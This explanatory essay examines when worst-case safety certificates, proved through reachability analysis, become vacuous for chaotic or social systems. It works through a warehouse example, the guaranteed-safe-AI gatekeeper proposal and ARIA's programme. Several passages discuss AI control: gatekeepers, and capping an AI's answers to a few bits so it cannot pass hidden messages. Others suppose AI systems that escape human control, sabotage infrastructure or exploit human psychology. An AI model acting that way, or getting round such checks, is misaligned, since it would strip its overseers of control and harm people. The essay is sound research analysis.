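# When worst-case safety bounds become vacuous for chaotic and strategic social systems

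## Reachable sets and what a safety certificate says

A worst-case safety bound is a mathematical guarantee that a system will stay out of certain unacceptable states in every circumstance that a model allows, however unlikely. Control engineers prove such bounds for insulin pumps, power networks and self-driving cars. Some AI safety researchers want to hold AI systems to the same standard, so that an AI could act only after a proof that no disaster can follow. The proof has to cover everything the surroundings might do in response. That range is modest for a motor or an electrical load, but for a market, an electorate or an opponent it can be so large that the proof either fails for every action or succeeds without ruling out any outcome that people feared. A bound is then *vacuous*, meaning true but useless.

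The usual route to such a bound is reachability analysis, which works out every state a system could get into. A small case is enough to introduce its parts. A warehouse stocks one good and has room for 100 units. Its *state*, x, is the number of units on hand, and it starts at 50. Each week the manager takes an *action*, an order u of anything from 0 to 20 units, and customers then take away w units, the *disturbance*. The *dynamics*, the rule that carries one week's state to the next, are

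x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − w(t)

Tarraf and Bauso (2011), in *Finite Alphabet Control of Logistic Networks with Discrete Uncertainty*, study this equation for networks of factories, warehouses and transport routes, the simplest of which is a single warehouse. They want the stock to stay above zero, to guard against shortages, and below the storage capacity, so the *unsafe set* is any stock under 0 (goods the warehouse owes its customers) or over 100. The *horizon* is the number of weeks the manager wants the guarantee to cover.

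The manager cannot predict demand. The model contains only a *disturbance set*, W, which might specify that customers take between 8 and 12 units in any week. W carries no probabilities. Modellers call this *nondeterminism*, which is slightly confusing because the word suggests chance, whereas the model only lists which disturbances are possible, as Maler (2014) explains in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would also describe people as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof must cover. Nobody has to estimate a distribution, which *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) counts as an advantage in inventory control. The drawback is that the proof gives a year in which customers take 12 units every week as much weight as a year of ordinary trade.

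The *reachable set* at week t, R(t), contains every stock level that some allowed starting point and some allowed run of demand could produce by then. Each week's set follows from the one before:

R(t+1) = { x + u − w : x in R(t), u allowed, w in W }

That is, the next set contains every state that can be reached from the current set by an allowed action and an allowed disturbance. If the manager may place any order from 0 to 20, a stock of 50 can become anything from 38 to 62. To judge one *policy* (a rule for choosing actions), the analyst restricts u to the value the policy prescribes. Under the policy "always order 10", R(1) runs from 48 to 52, R(2) from 46 to 54, and R(t) from 50 − 2t to 50 + 2t. The set just fits between the limits in week 25 and crosses both in week 26, so the policy is safe for only 25 weeks.

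Maler compares computing a reachable set to running every possible simulation at once. Running simulations one at a time takes less computation but can miss violations. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations found no violation, but a more exhaustive search found one quite easily.

### Why the computed set is larger than the true one

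The arithmetic in the warehouse is exact, which is unusual. Even for general linear systems, nobody can compute the exact reachable set, according to *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022). For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof of this for systems with just three variables that move at a constant velocity within each region. Analysts therefore settle for an *over-approximation*, a set with a convenient shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, that contains the whole reachable set and usually more.

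Overestimating the reachable set keeps the method *sound*, meaning that it never certifies as safe something that is unsafe in the model. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set inside it. If the larger set does contain unsafe states, the check alone cannot show whether the true set contains any of them or they all lie in the margin that the approximation added. For this reason, *Power System CBFs* (2026), on controllers for electricity networks, calls its certificate "sound and one-sided".

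Suppose the manager's software records stock only in multiples of ten and rounds every range outward to stay sound. For the policy of always ordering 10, it gets the following.

| Week | True reachable set | Set in the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 52 | 40 to 60 |
| 2 | 46 to 54 | 30 to 70 |
| 3 | 44 to 56 | 20 to 80 |
| 4 | 42 to 58 | 10 to 90 |
| 5 | 40 to 60 | 0 to 100 |
| 6 | 38 to 62 | −10 to 110 |

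The software certifies the policy for only five weeks, although the policy is safe for 25. Each rounding starts from a range that the previous rounding already stretched, so the errors compound, which is called the wrapping effect.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a medical example of an analysis that could not certify safety. They proved that one version of an insulin-dosing algorithm keeps a patient's blood glucose below 260 mg/dl over 24 hours, but they could not prove this for another version. A patient on that other version may well stay below 260 all day. To prove that a danger is real, an analyst needs an inner approximation, which is a set that lies wholly within the true reachable set. If this set touches an unsafe state, the system can reach that state. Wetzlinger and colleagues compute inner approximations for linear systems.

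The excess matters more in some tasks than in others. *VESPA* (2026), which verifies learned control policies, divided the starting states of one task into 1,024 regions and simulated 1,024 episodes from each. For each of the six policies tested, over-approximation could explain the failed check in at most 18 regions. In another task, over-approximation affected how many steps the software could verify. Even with better software, some safe systems will fail certification. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that any certification method fixed in advance will fail to cover some AI agents, even agents whose behaviour is trivially safe, so failure to certify a system is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

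### Guarantees without an end date

By computing week by week, the manager can cover a finite horizon. For unlimited time, Maler notes that the analyst can stop once the newest set lies inside the sets already computed, because no new states can appear after that. This is not guaranteed to happen, and under "always order 10" it never does, because the range widens every week.

A policy that reacts to the stock does better. Suppose the manager orders 60 − x, which brings stock plus order to 60. Next week's stock is then 60 − w, which lies between 48 and 52, and the same is true every week after. That range is an *invariant set*, meaning that once the stock is inside, no allowed sequence of demand can push it out. Since the range lies between 0 and 100, the policy is safe indefinitely.

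Invariant sets do not always exist. For a single warehouse, Tarraf and Bauso's theorem reduces to two requirements: one allowed order must be at least as large as every possible demand, and one must be no larger than any possible demand. Orders of 0 to 20 meet both requirements when demand ranges from 8 to 12. If demand can reach 30, they fail the first. A bigger warehouse would not help, because enough consecutive weeks of demand at 30 will exhaust any stock replenished by at most 20 a week.

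An analyst can also find this out by computing backward from the unsafe states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recommends this variant for finding the states from which safety is guaranteed. With demand of up to 30, a stock under 10 could run out within a week whatever the manager orders, and a stock under 20 could run out within two. Within nine weeks, any stock the warehouse can hold could run out.

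### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes putting a check of this kind, called a *gatekeeper*, between an AI system and the world. The gatekeeper uses a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the environment responds to the AI's actions, and a *safety specification*, which formally states which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI system is deployed only if a *certificate* shows that it meets the specification relative to the world model.

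A certificate is a proof in a form that a very simple program can check. A short certificate for the warehouse policy consists of the ordering rule and the numbers 48 and 52. The checker confirms that the first week's stock falls in that range, that no demand from 8 to 12 can move it out, and that the range lies between 0 and 100. Checking this rule takes a few subtractions, even though finding a good one may take ingenuity. Dalrymple therefore wants to let powerful, untrusted AI systems search for proofs while people trust only the checker.

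His guarantee is somewhat looser than the warehouse's. It caps the probability of an unsafe outcome for every starting condition in a given set, so it has a worst-case part and a probabilistic part. He applies his gate once, before deployment. *SafeCommit* (2026) applies one to each action: the controller may choose only actions for which no uncertified possibility remains. If there are none, it looks for more information, and if no inquiry seems worth making, it defers, passes the decision up or abstains.

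Dalrymple's plan relied politically on timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges such consensus less likely than before and shifts the programme toward verification tools and the resilience of society. The logic of the gatekeeper is unchanged, so its safety bounds can still be vacuous.

### Two ways to certify nothing of use

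Now suppose the manager knows much less about customers. They might buy nothing in a given week, or want 80 units in a panic, so W runs from 0 to 80. The stock is still 50.

The gatekeeper checks one week ahead. An order of 20 fails because it leaves the stock anywhere from −10 to 70. Every smaller order fails by more, and ordering nothing leaves the stock anywhere from −30 to 50. This is the first form of vacuity, in which the gatekeeper refuses every action, including inaction. A gate like *SafeCommit*'s would defer or abstain here, but that is sensible only where waiting is safe, and in the warehouse waiting is the action most likely to leave the shelves empty.

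Whether inaction fails depends on the wording of the specification. Dalrymple's sample specification counts only harm to people who would have escaped it had the AI done nothing, so doing nothing passes automatically. A single order of 20 also passes, because any demand that exceeds 70 units would have exceeded 50 too. Three such orders in a row fail, because if nobody buys, the stock climbs to 110 and overflows, which would not have happened had the manager ordered nothing. Where every worthwhile action might conceivably leave someone worse off, this specification permits only inaction, which spares the gatekeeper a contradiction but hardly makes the certificate more useful.

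The manager could instead loosen the specification until some action passes. Ordering 20 units a week for four weeks leaves the stock between −190 and 130. This certificate is sound and easy to check, and it rules out a backlog of 200 units, but it still allows an empty or overflowing warehouse, the only outcomes the manager was worried about. This is the second form of vacuity, in which the action passes but the certified range is so wide that it includes every feared outcome. A probabilistic certificate is vacuous in the same way if it proves only that the chance of disaster is at most 100 per cent.

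All these ranges are exact, so neither failure comes from crude computation. The ranges are wide because W is wide, and the manager can always narrow W again. But Tarraf and Bauso say that their demand set represents day-to-day uncertainty and that nobody can exclude rare, much larger shocks. If customers ask for 80 one week, a certificate for demands of 8 to 12 is still a correct proof about its model, but the warehouse runs out.

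## The proposal to bound human behaviour by sets, and the dispute over it

The warehouse manager needs a demand set narrow enough for some order to pass and wide enough to include demand in a bad week. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same problem on a much larger scale in their framework, *guaranteed safe AI*, because the AI systems it covers would act among people.

Besides a world model and a safety specification, the framework has a *verifier*, which supplies the proof or bound. By definition, the world model should cover every potential future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification. It should over-approximate those effects conservatively only "if feasible". Where nobody can find a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker assurances, such as an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm that converges with more computation. An AI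 system could therefore count as guaranteed safe without a sound bound on what people will do.

They sort world models into six levels according to how much safety each would give if it worked. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the warehouse's customers.

| Level | World model | For the warehouse's customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the AI's training data and design | The AI learns to order from past sales |
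| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A neural network imitates weekly demand |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | Software proposes reasons why customers buy, and economists check that it gives their own models enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Economists read and approve every assumption about why customers buy |
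| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Someone derives limits on demand from the physics of the customers and their surroundings |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof must hold whatever customers do |

Level 5 cannot work for customers, because no order can pass if demand could be any number. Dalrymple and colleagues say that an engineer might hold sensors to this standard but not social phenomena, and they allow one system to mix levels. They doubt that engineers can always write an accurate enough model by hand when an AI deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. A machine would then have to learn the model, and learned models are prone to confident mistakes in novel situations. Bayesian methods, which weigh many candidate models by the evidence, would solve this in theory, but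 the exact versions usually take too much computation.

### A set of behaviours for every person

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and easy to inspect would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They would rather give up some accuracy to keep the model easy to inspect, so they make it nondeterministic. The model gives each person a separate set of possible behaviours, so the verifier has to check every combination.

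Suppose 80 households live near the warehouse and each buys either one unit a week or none. This model makes no psychological assumptions, and anyone can understand it. But it allows any total from 0 to 80 units, the same demand set that led the gatekeeper to refuse every order. To narrow the range back to 8 to 12 units, the modeller has to rule out most combinations of purchases, which requires a claim about how households influence one another.

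The listed behaviours may involve chance, which helps somewhat. If each household buys with a probability between 10 and 15 per cent, expected demand lies between 8 and 12 units. Actual demand will usually stay fairly close to that range if households decide independently, which they don't in a panic. With nondeterminism, the modeller doesn't have to predict what any one person will do, but still has to know what people might do together.

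### Putting the uncertainty into the model

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. A critic may therefore doubt that any model of the world could be accurate enough to support a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and they give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and a proof covers n steps, the policy will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

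(1 − ε)^n

Suppose that demand falls outside 8 to 12 units in one week out of a hundred. The policy of ordering 60 − x, which was safe indefinitely in the model, now has only a 0.99^52, or about 59 per cent, guaranteed chance of staying safe for a year. To raise that to 99 per cent, the manager would need to know that demand falls outside the range at most once in about 5,200 weeks, or a century, and few warehouses have sales records that long.

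The manager could make ε smaller by widening the demand set, until at 0 to 80 units the model is almost never wrong and the gatekeeper permits nothing. Uncertainty about demand must either widen the set, which makes actions harder to certify, or raise ε, which weakens the certificate.

The formula also assumes that ε stays small whatever has happened so far, including what the AI has done. This is doubtful because people adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. That record stops being a good guide to the car's future safety if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also tell designers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

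This reply addresses the charge that the proof would be unsound but leaves open whether the proof would be vacuous. That is because Dalrymple and colleagues intend the guarantee to weaken as the model becomes less reliable, and the formula allows it to weaken to zero.

### From dangerous plans to good models

Dalrymple and colleagues' next, more ambitious reply is that if AI systems can become powerful enough to seriously endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. They argue that in many of the scenarios that most worry AI safety researchers, an AI escapes human control by making complicated plans and carrying them out reliably, which would be impossible in a world too chaotic to model.

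But a gatekeeper may need more accuracy than a planner. Suppose a saboteur wants a warehouse to run out of stock. It holds 50 units, and the manager can order at most 20 a week. If the saboteur buys 30 a week, the stock falls by at least 10 units a week whatever the other customers do, so by the sixth week the warehouse owes goods it does not have. The saboteur needs to know nothing about the other customers. But to prove that the warehouse will never run out, the manager would need to know the most that all customers together could ever take.

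In terms of reachable sets, the saboteur needs one policy for which R(t) ends inside a target. The gatekeeper needs R(t) to avoid every unsafe state under whatever policy the AI proposes. Both must allow for every disturbance, but the saboteur can search for a policy whose outcome most disturbances would not change. The saboteur can also ignore side effects, whereas a safety specification for an AI among people would consist largely of limits on them.

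A planner can also use a rough model if it can correct its errors as it goes. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with a few extra springs. The robot beats many amateur players, although the simulation has no certified limit on its error. Feedback also helps a gatekeeper, as it did with the rule of ordering 60 − x. When the AI's whole task is to hold some quantity steady, the gap between planning and certifying may be small.

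An AI does not have to be reliable to be dangerous, either. A plan to crash a power grid is alarming even if it works only one time in ten, but a safety certificate that failed nine times in ten would be worthless. An AI might also do great damage by accident, without accurately modelling the consequences.

The inference has another problem. A gatekeeper blocks everything that lacks a proof, so it can stop the saboteur's plan without a good world model, but it needs one to let harmless and useful actions through. Even if every dangerous plan had a predictable outcome, the outcomes of ordinary actions, such as lending money or publishing a forecast, might still be too uncertain to certify.

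The AI's own model might also be of little use to a verifier. It could be implicit in a neural network, which would put it at Level 1. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction from assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but assurance requires causal knowledge of how safety changes when visibility deteriorates or a sensor degrades. According to Zou, today's world models usually leave causal dependencies, uncertainty bounds and operating assumptions outside the model, and a proof needs all three.

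The argument does show that an AI could reliably steer a society toward some outcome only if that society were predictable in at least some respects, which a verifier might also be able to use. But the evidence of this predictability would appear at the same time as the dangerous AI, which is late to start building a gatekeeper.

### Assumptions in every method

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the objection from chaos would apply to every strategy for safe AI, because all of them depend on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model only makes those beliefs explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either.

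Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accepts formal verification as one part of a portfolio but thinks this framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing the feared outcomes and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen. He has experience with formal tools, having maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users.

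Stating assumptions openly lets people monitor them. A manager who has written down "8 to 12 units" will notice the first week in which customers take 13, while one who orders by instinct may not. But the warning comes only after the assumption has failed, and it helps only if the manager still has a safe fallback.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because testers and threat modellers usually claim less than that they can *ensure* safety. Dalrymple and colleagues are probably right that no other method could ensure it where no adequate model exists, but a modest claim with some evidence behind it can be more useful than a proof that permits no action.

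### Over-approximations that could be useful

Some critics go further and seriously doubt that an approximation of the real world could be both sound and non-vacuous. Part of their argument is about *initial conditions*, the facts about the present from which a model starts. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, nobody will soon have enough data to predict in detail how a person will respond to a new virus, let alone to a new argument. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

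A sound model can be vague. It may guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. It may also start from a range. If a warehouse holds anywhere from 40 to 60 units and the manager orders 60 − x, where x is the current stock, next week's stock will be between 48 and 52, the same range as if the model had started from an exact count. If the manager always orders 10 units instead, the starting range of 20 units stays at least that wide. In a chaotic system, the range would grow even if demand were perfectly known.

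Viruses are a more ambitious example. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would take an impossible amount of data, but to show that a virus cannot infect people at all, it might be enough to show that it cannot enter a human cell. A checker would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus passes. The test would also ban some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but it would still keep most of its value.

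Nobody can yet run such a test reliably. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that their products are safe for humans. He considers this far beyond present biology, in which much human RNA still has no known function. Engineers might well prove that a simpler machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, but the board would still have to judge whether those sequences were safe.

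Still, the over-approximation in the virus example is useful only because infection depends on a small, local and quick step that harmless products can mostly do without. It is hard to find a comparable step for a bank run or a riot. People have to learn something before they panic, but a gatekeeper that banned every action from which they might learn something would ban nearly everything.

Some defenders of the framework prefer a narrower claim that avoids such cases. They limit guaranteed safe AI to domains that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions reliably average out over large numbers. It also excludes chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify safety formally for something as open-ended as natural language.

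This is a reasonable restriction, but it is hard to reconcile with one reason for wanting guarantees, which is that future AI systems may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. It is unclear how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A set of behaviours wide enough to be sound might have to include giving in to almost any request, and then the gatekeeper would block all conversation.

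Defenders would instead limit what the AI can express. It would work only on formally stated problems, and it would have to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could choose only whether to give that answer or decline, so it could add at most one bit of information of its own. A designer could relax this by allowing more bits, up to a fixed cap. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, for example, the AI's choice among them could carry ten bits. The designer then needs no model of the reader's psychology to limit hidden messages, but the method works only where correct answers are few and a machine can check them. Nobody has shown how much valuable work fits that description, though negotiation and most kinds of advice clearly do not.

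### Where ARIA's programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to try the framework on real systems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on applications of the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. One Oxford team would use probabilistic models to analyse AI tools for business processes. Another, SAGEflex, would help AI systems coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Households own these devices, so their habits affect the grid. The SAGEflex team planned to produce safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform, but these all come before a guarantee.

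A third team, led by the start-up HASH, studied medicine supply chains, a problem close to the warehouse one. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. As ARIA and Oxford describe them, none of the three projects has demonstrated a certified bound on what customers, households or markets will do.

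Dalrymple then stopped the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million for that strand went toward verification tools. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, but let the existing projects finish. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In January 2026 he told the Guardian, in remarks that appear in Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'*, that he doubted the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He recommended controlling and mitigating the downsides.

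The programme's first priority is now cybersecurity. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA offers £20 million to teams that build software with machine-checked proofs of its security and to a separate team that tries to break it. ARIA argues that proofs suit this domain because the ways to attack code over a network are bounded and can in principle be fully described. To keep them bounded, ARIA excludes social engineering, in which attackers trick people into letting them in, as well as misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It also cites estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. As of late 2026, ARIA had not announced which teams it would fund.

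The theoretical work continues, and its stated aim is to soundly over-approximate a wide range of domains. Of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists, 15 are still active, and most concern mathematical languages for writing world models. No project title mentions markets, institutions or populations. Ammann's revised thesis names epidemiology and macroeconomics as possible later subjects, in a programme due to end in late 2027. In these fields she proposes using formal methods to make scientific models easier to audit and combine, not to certify autonomous AI. She suggests that verifiers may have to check such models for consistency instead of correctness.

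## How small uncertainties fill the state space

Even if modellers describe a society correctly and measure its present state to within a millionth, a verifier may compute a reachable set that covers almost every state the society could be in. This can happen because the software encloses the true set in a shape that fits badly, adding error at every step. Better software can fix that error, but it cannot help when the true set itself becomes that large.

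### Growth that comes from the enclosure

The warehouse software overestimated the range because it rounded stock to multiples of ten. With two or more variables, the wrapping effect occurs even without rounding.

The standard example comes from Ramon Moore, who founded interval analysis (calculation with ranges in place of numbers) in the 1960s. A point circles the origin according to

x′ = y,  y′ = −x

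where the prime means the rate of change. If the starting point could lie anywhere in a small square, the square travels around the origin and turns as it goes, but keeps its size and shape. Now suppose that the software can store only boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. After a turn of 45 degrees, the box has to reach the corners of the tilted square, so it is √2 times as wide as the square and, as Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, point out, has twice its area. The next step starts from this larger box and treats its empty corners as possible states. Zhang (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, follows a square of width 0.1 through eight such steps. The true square is then back where it began, but the box is 1.6 wide. After 20 steps it would be 2^10, or about 1,000, times too wide.

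A general condition tells an analyst when to expect this. Suppose that each step multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a constant:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b

The *spectral radius* of A, written ρ(A), is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It sets the long-run rate at which differences between starting points grow or shrink, and if it is below 1, those differences die out. The widths of the boxes depend on |A|, which is A with every minus sign removed, because subtracting one range from another adds their widths. If one quantity lies between 4 and 6 and another between 1 and 3, the difference lies between 1 and 5. Boxes therefore grow without limit whenever ρ(|A|) is above 1, even if ρ(A) is below 1. For the 45-degree turn, ρ(A) is 1 and ρ(|A|) is √2. If A has no negative entries, the two are equal and the boxes grow no faster than the true set.

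*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives an extreme example from signal processing. Each new value of a filter is 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small input. In simulations the values settle near 14, but the interval computed to enclose them is 0.1 wide at the first step, 117 at the tenth and about 10^33 at the hundredth. The minus sign makes the filter settle, but interval widths add even when the values are subtracted. The interval therefore grows according to ρ(|A|), the spectral radius of the filter's matrix A with every entry made positive, which is about 2.2, while ρ(A) is only about 0.95.

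Bounds for the warehouse rule of ordering 60 − x can go wrong in the same way. If the stock is anywhere from 40 to 60, the order is anywhere from 0 to 20. Software that adds these ranges and subtracts demand of 8 to 12 gets a stock of 28 to 72, but the true range is 48 to 52. The software ignores the fact that orders are large exactly when stock is low. Specialists call this the dependency problem.

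### Better shapes and what they cost

Rudolf Lohner's method turns the axes along with the set. At each step, it computes new perpendicular axes from the matrix and stores the box in them. For a fixed matrix with a full set of eigenvectors, the effect of the starting width then grows or shrinks like ρ(A)^n over n steps, apart from a constant factor, so most of the artificial growth disappears. According to Revol, the work per step rises with the cube of the number of variables. When Zhang used small boxes to cover the rotating square to within 0.02, 85 boxes were enough at every stage of a full turn with Lohner's axes, while the number kept rising with fixed axes.

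Lohner's boxes have flat sides, so they fit poorly around the curved sets that nonlinear dynamics produce. A *Taylor model* handles this by storing a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Neher and colleagues write e^x, for x between −0.69 and 0.69, as 1 + x + x²/2, give or take 0.112. The polynomial also reduces the dependency problem because it preserves how quantities depend on one another. Neher and colleagues expect Taylor models to help most with nonlinear equations, particularly when the starting set is large or the time period is long.

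The polynomials can become very long. One of degree ten in ten variables has 184,756 coefficients. The leftover interval is also still an interval, and it still wraps. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, shows this near an unstable equilibrium where each step is approximately

A = ( 6.2  −3.8 ; 6.3  −3.7 )

The matrix A has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, so nearby states eventually separate by a factor of two per step. But ρ(|A|), the spectral radius of the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, is 10, and a Taylor model without other precautions widens about tenfold per step. After 15 steps, the bound on an initial error of 10^−15 would grow to around 1, while the true error would still be at most a few billionths.

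Neumaier therefore wanted to combine Taylor models with other techniques, and thought *zonotopes* the most promising. A zonotope is the shape made by adding line segments together. Two segments can make a square, and adding a third can make a hexagon. If a linear step rotates or stretches a zonotope, the result is another zonotope, so the software doesn't need to enclose it in anything larger. But each new disturbance adds segments, and eventually the software has to merge some of them, which brings back a little of the excess.

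The analyst can also cut the starting set into pieces, follow each one separately and take the union of the results. Smaller pieces reduce the wrapping error. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents a method that cuts only where and when the boxes are growing fastest. On one benchmark, the method produced reachable sets that were 33 per cent more accurate than those of the best existing partitioning methods, in a quarter of the time.

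Splitting also helps with sets that no single convex shape fits. In an example Zhang takes from older work, a line segment bends into a parabola, and any convex shape around it includes points well away from the curve. Many small boxes can follow the curve closely, but it took 213 to get within 0.3 and 46,421 to get within 0.02.

### Growth that belongs to the system

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a bound on how fast their boxes can widen. The bound depends on the initial width of each piece, the error in analysing the neural network, and how fast the system's states diverge. Splitting reduces the width and a better network verifier reduces the error, but neither changes how fast the states diverge.

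The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures this rate. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and in a chaotic system it is positive. Two states that start a small distance δ apart will be roughly δe^(λt) apart at time t. If the user can tolerate an uncertainty of Δ, the prediction is useful until δe^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the usable horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

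Neumaier derives a similar limit for computed boxes, with the logarithm of ρ(|A|) in place of λ. Wrapping shortens the horizon by making the system look more unstable than it is. In his example, uncertainty appears to grow tenfold per step when it actually doubles, which cuts the horizon to about 30 per cent of its true length. A perfect set representation would restore the full horizon T but could not extend it further.

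Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, better measurement extends it only a little. Dividing δ by 1,000 always adds the same amount of time, however accurate the measurements already were.

The *logistic map* shows this with very little machinery. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with

x → 4x(1 − x)

Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small differences double at each step on average. If x is known to within an interval one millionth wide, the formula gives a horizon of ln(1,000,000)/ln 2, or about 20 steps, before the interval covers everything from 0 to 1.

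To check the estimate exactly for this map, we can write x as sin²(πθ/2), where θ also runs from 0 to 1. Each step then doubles θ and folds any part beyond 1 back into the range. An interval of width δ in x has a width of at least 2δ/π in θ. Once repeated doubling brings this minimum width to 2, the folded interval must cover the whole range. The third column of the table gives the step by which this has happened, wherever the interval starts. The last column shows how soon naive interval arithmetic loses all information.

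| Starting width | Horizon from the formula | Range certainly full | Naive computed width reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 10 steps | by step 12 | by step 5 |
| 10^−6 | 20 steps | by step 22 | by step 10 |
| 10^−9 | 30 steps | by step 32 | by step 15 |
| 10^−12 | 40 steps | by step 42 | by step 20 |

The naive method treats x and 1 − x as independent, so its interval widens at least fourfold per step. An analyst can avoid this by rewriting the map as 1 − (2x − 1)², in which x appears only once. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact set, and the horizon for a starting width of one millionth rises from about 10 steps to about 20. Only a more precise measurement of x would extend it further, and 1,000 times more precision adds ten steps.

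The formula can also overestimate how long a bound stays informative, because λ is an average. Close to 0, the map stretches distances by almost four per step, and the interval from 0 to one millionth grows to fill the whole range in 11 steps. A worst-case proof has to allow for the fastest stretching anywhere in its starting set, so its bound may become vacuous well before T.

The reachable set always stays between 0 and 1, but this was known before the first step, so a certificate that x lies in that range is vacuous as a statement about x at step 30. Long-run averages can still be predictable in a system like this.

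### The Lorenz equations

Researchers often test their methods on three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid:

x′ = σ(y − x)
y′ = x(r − z) − y
z′ = xy − βz

The Lorenz equations have chaotic solutions at the usual values of σ = 10, r = 28 and β = 8/3. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis*, Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn (2016) ran the equations with β = 2.5 in CAPD, a library that computes intervals guaranteed to contain the solution. They started from the exact point (15, 15, 36) and used double-precision arithmetic, which has about 16 digits. After 25 time units the interval blew up and the run failed. Since the starting point had no measurement error, the initial δ came from the software's own rounding and approximation.

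Computing with more digits postpones the failure. In *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, Liao and Wang (2013) computed a solution with the usual parameter values to time 10,000. They used 4,180-digit numbers and a Taylor expansion of order 3,500, and the run took a little over nine days on 1,200 processors. They checked it against a run with 4,515 digits and order 3,600. The check is strong evidence that the solution is accurate, but not a proof by interval arithmetic.

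Liao and Wang's rule of thumb is that a simulation to time T needs a starting point accurate to 10^(−0.4T), which corresponds to a λ of about 0.92. A simulation to time 10,000 therefore needs 4,000 digits. With 16 digits the horizon is about 40, and Liao and Wang cite earlier tests in which 29 standard double-precision methods agreed until about 35. CAPD's horizon of 25 is not much shorter, considering that it has to guarantee its answer, although the value of β was slightly different.

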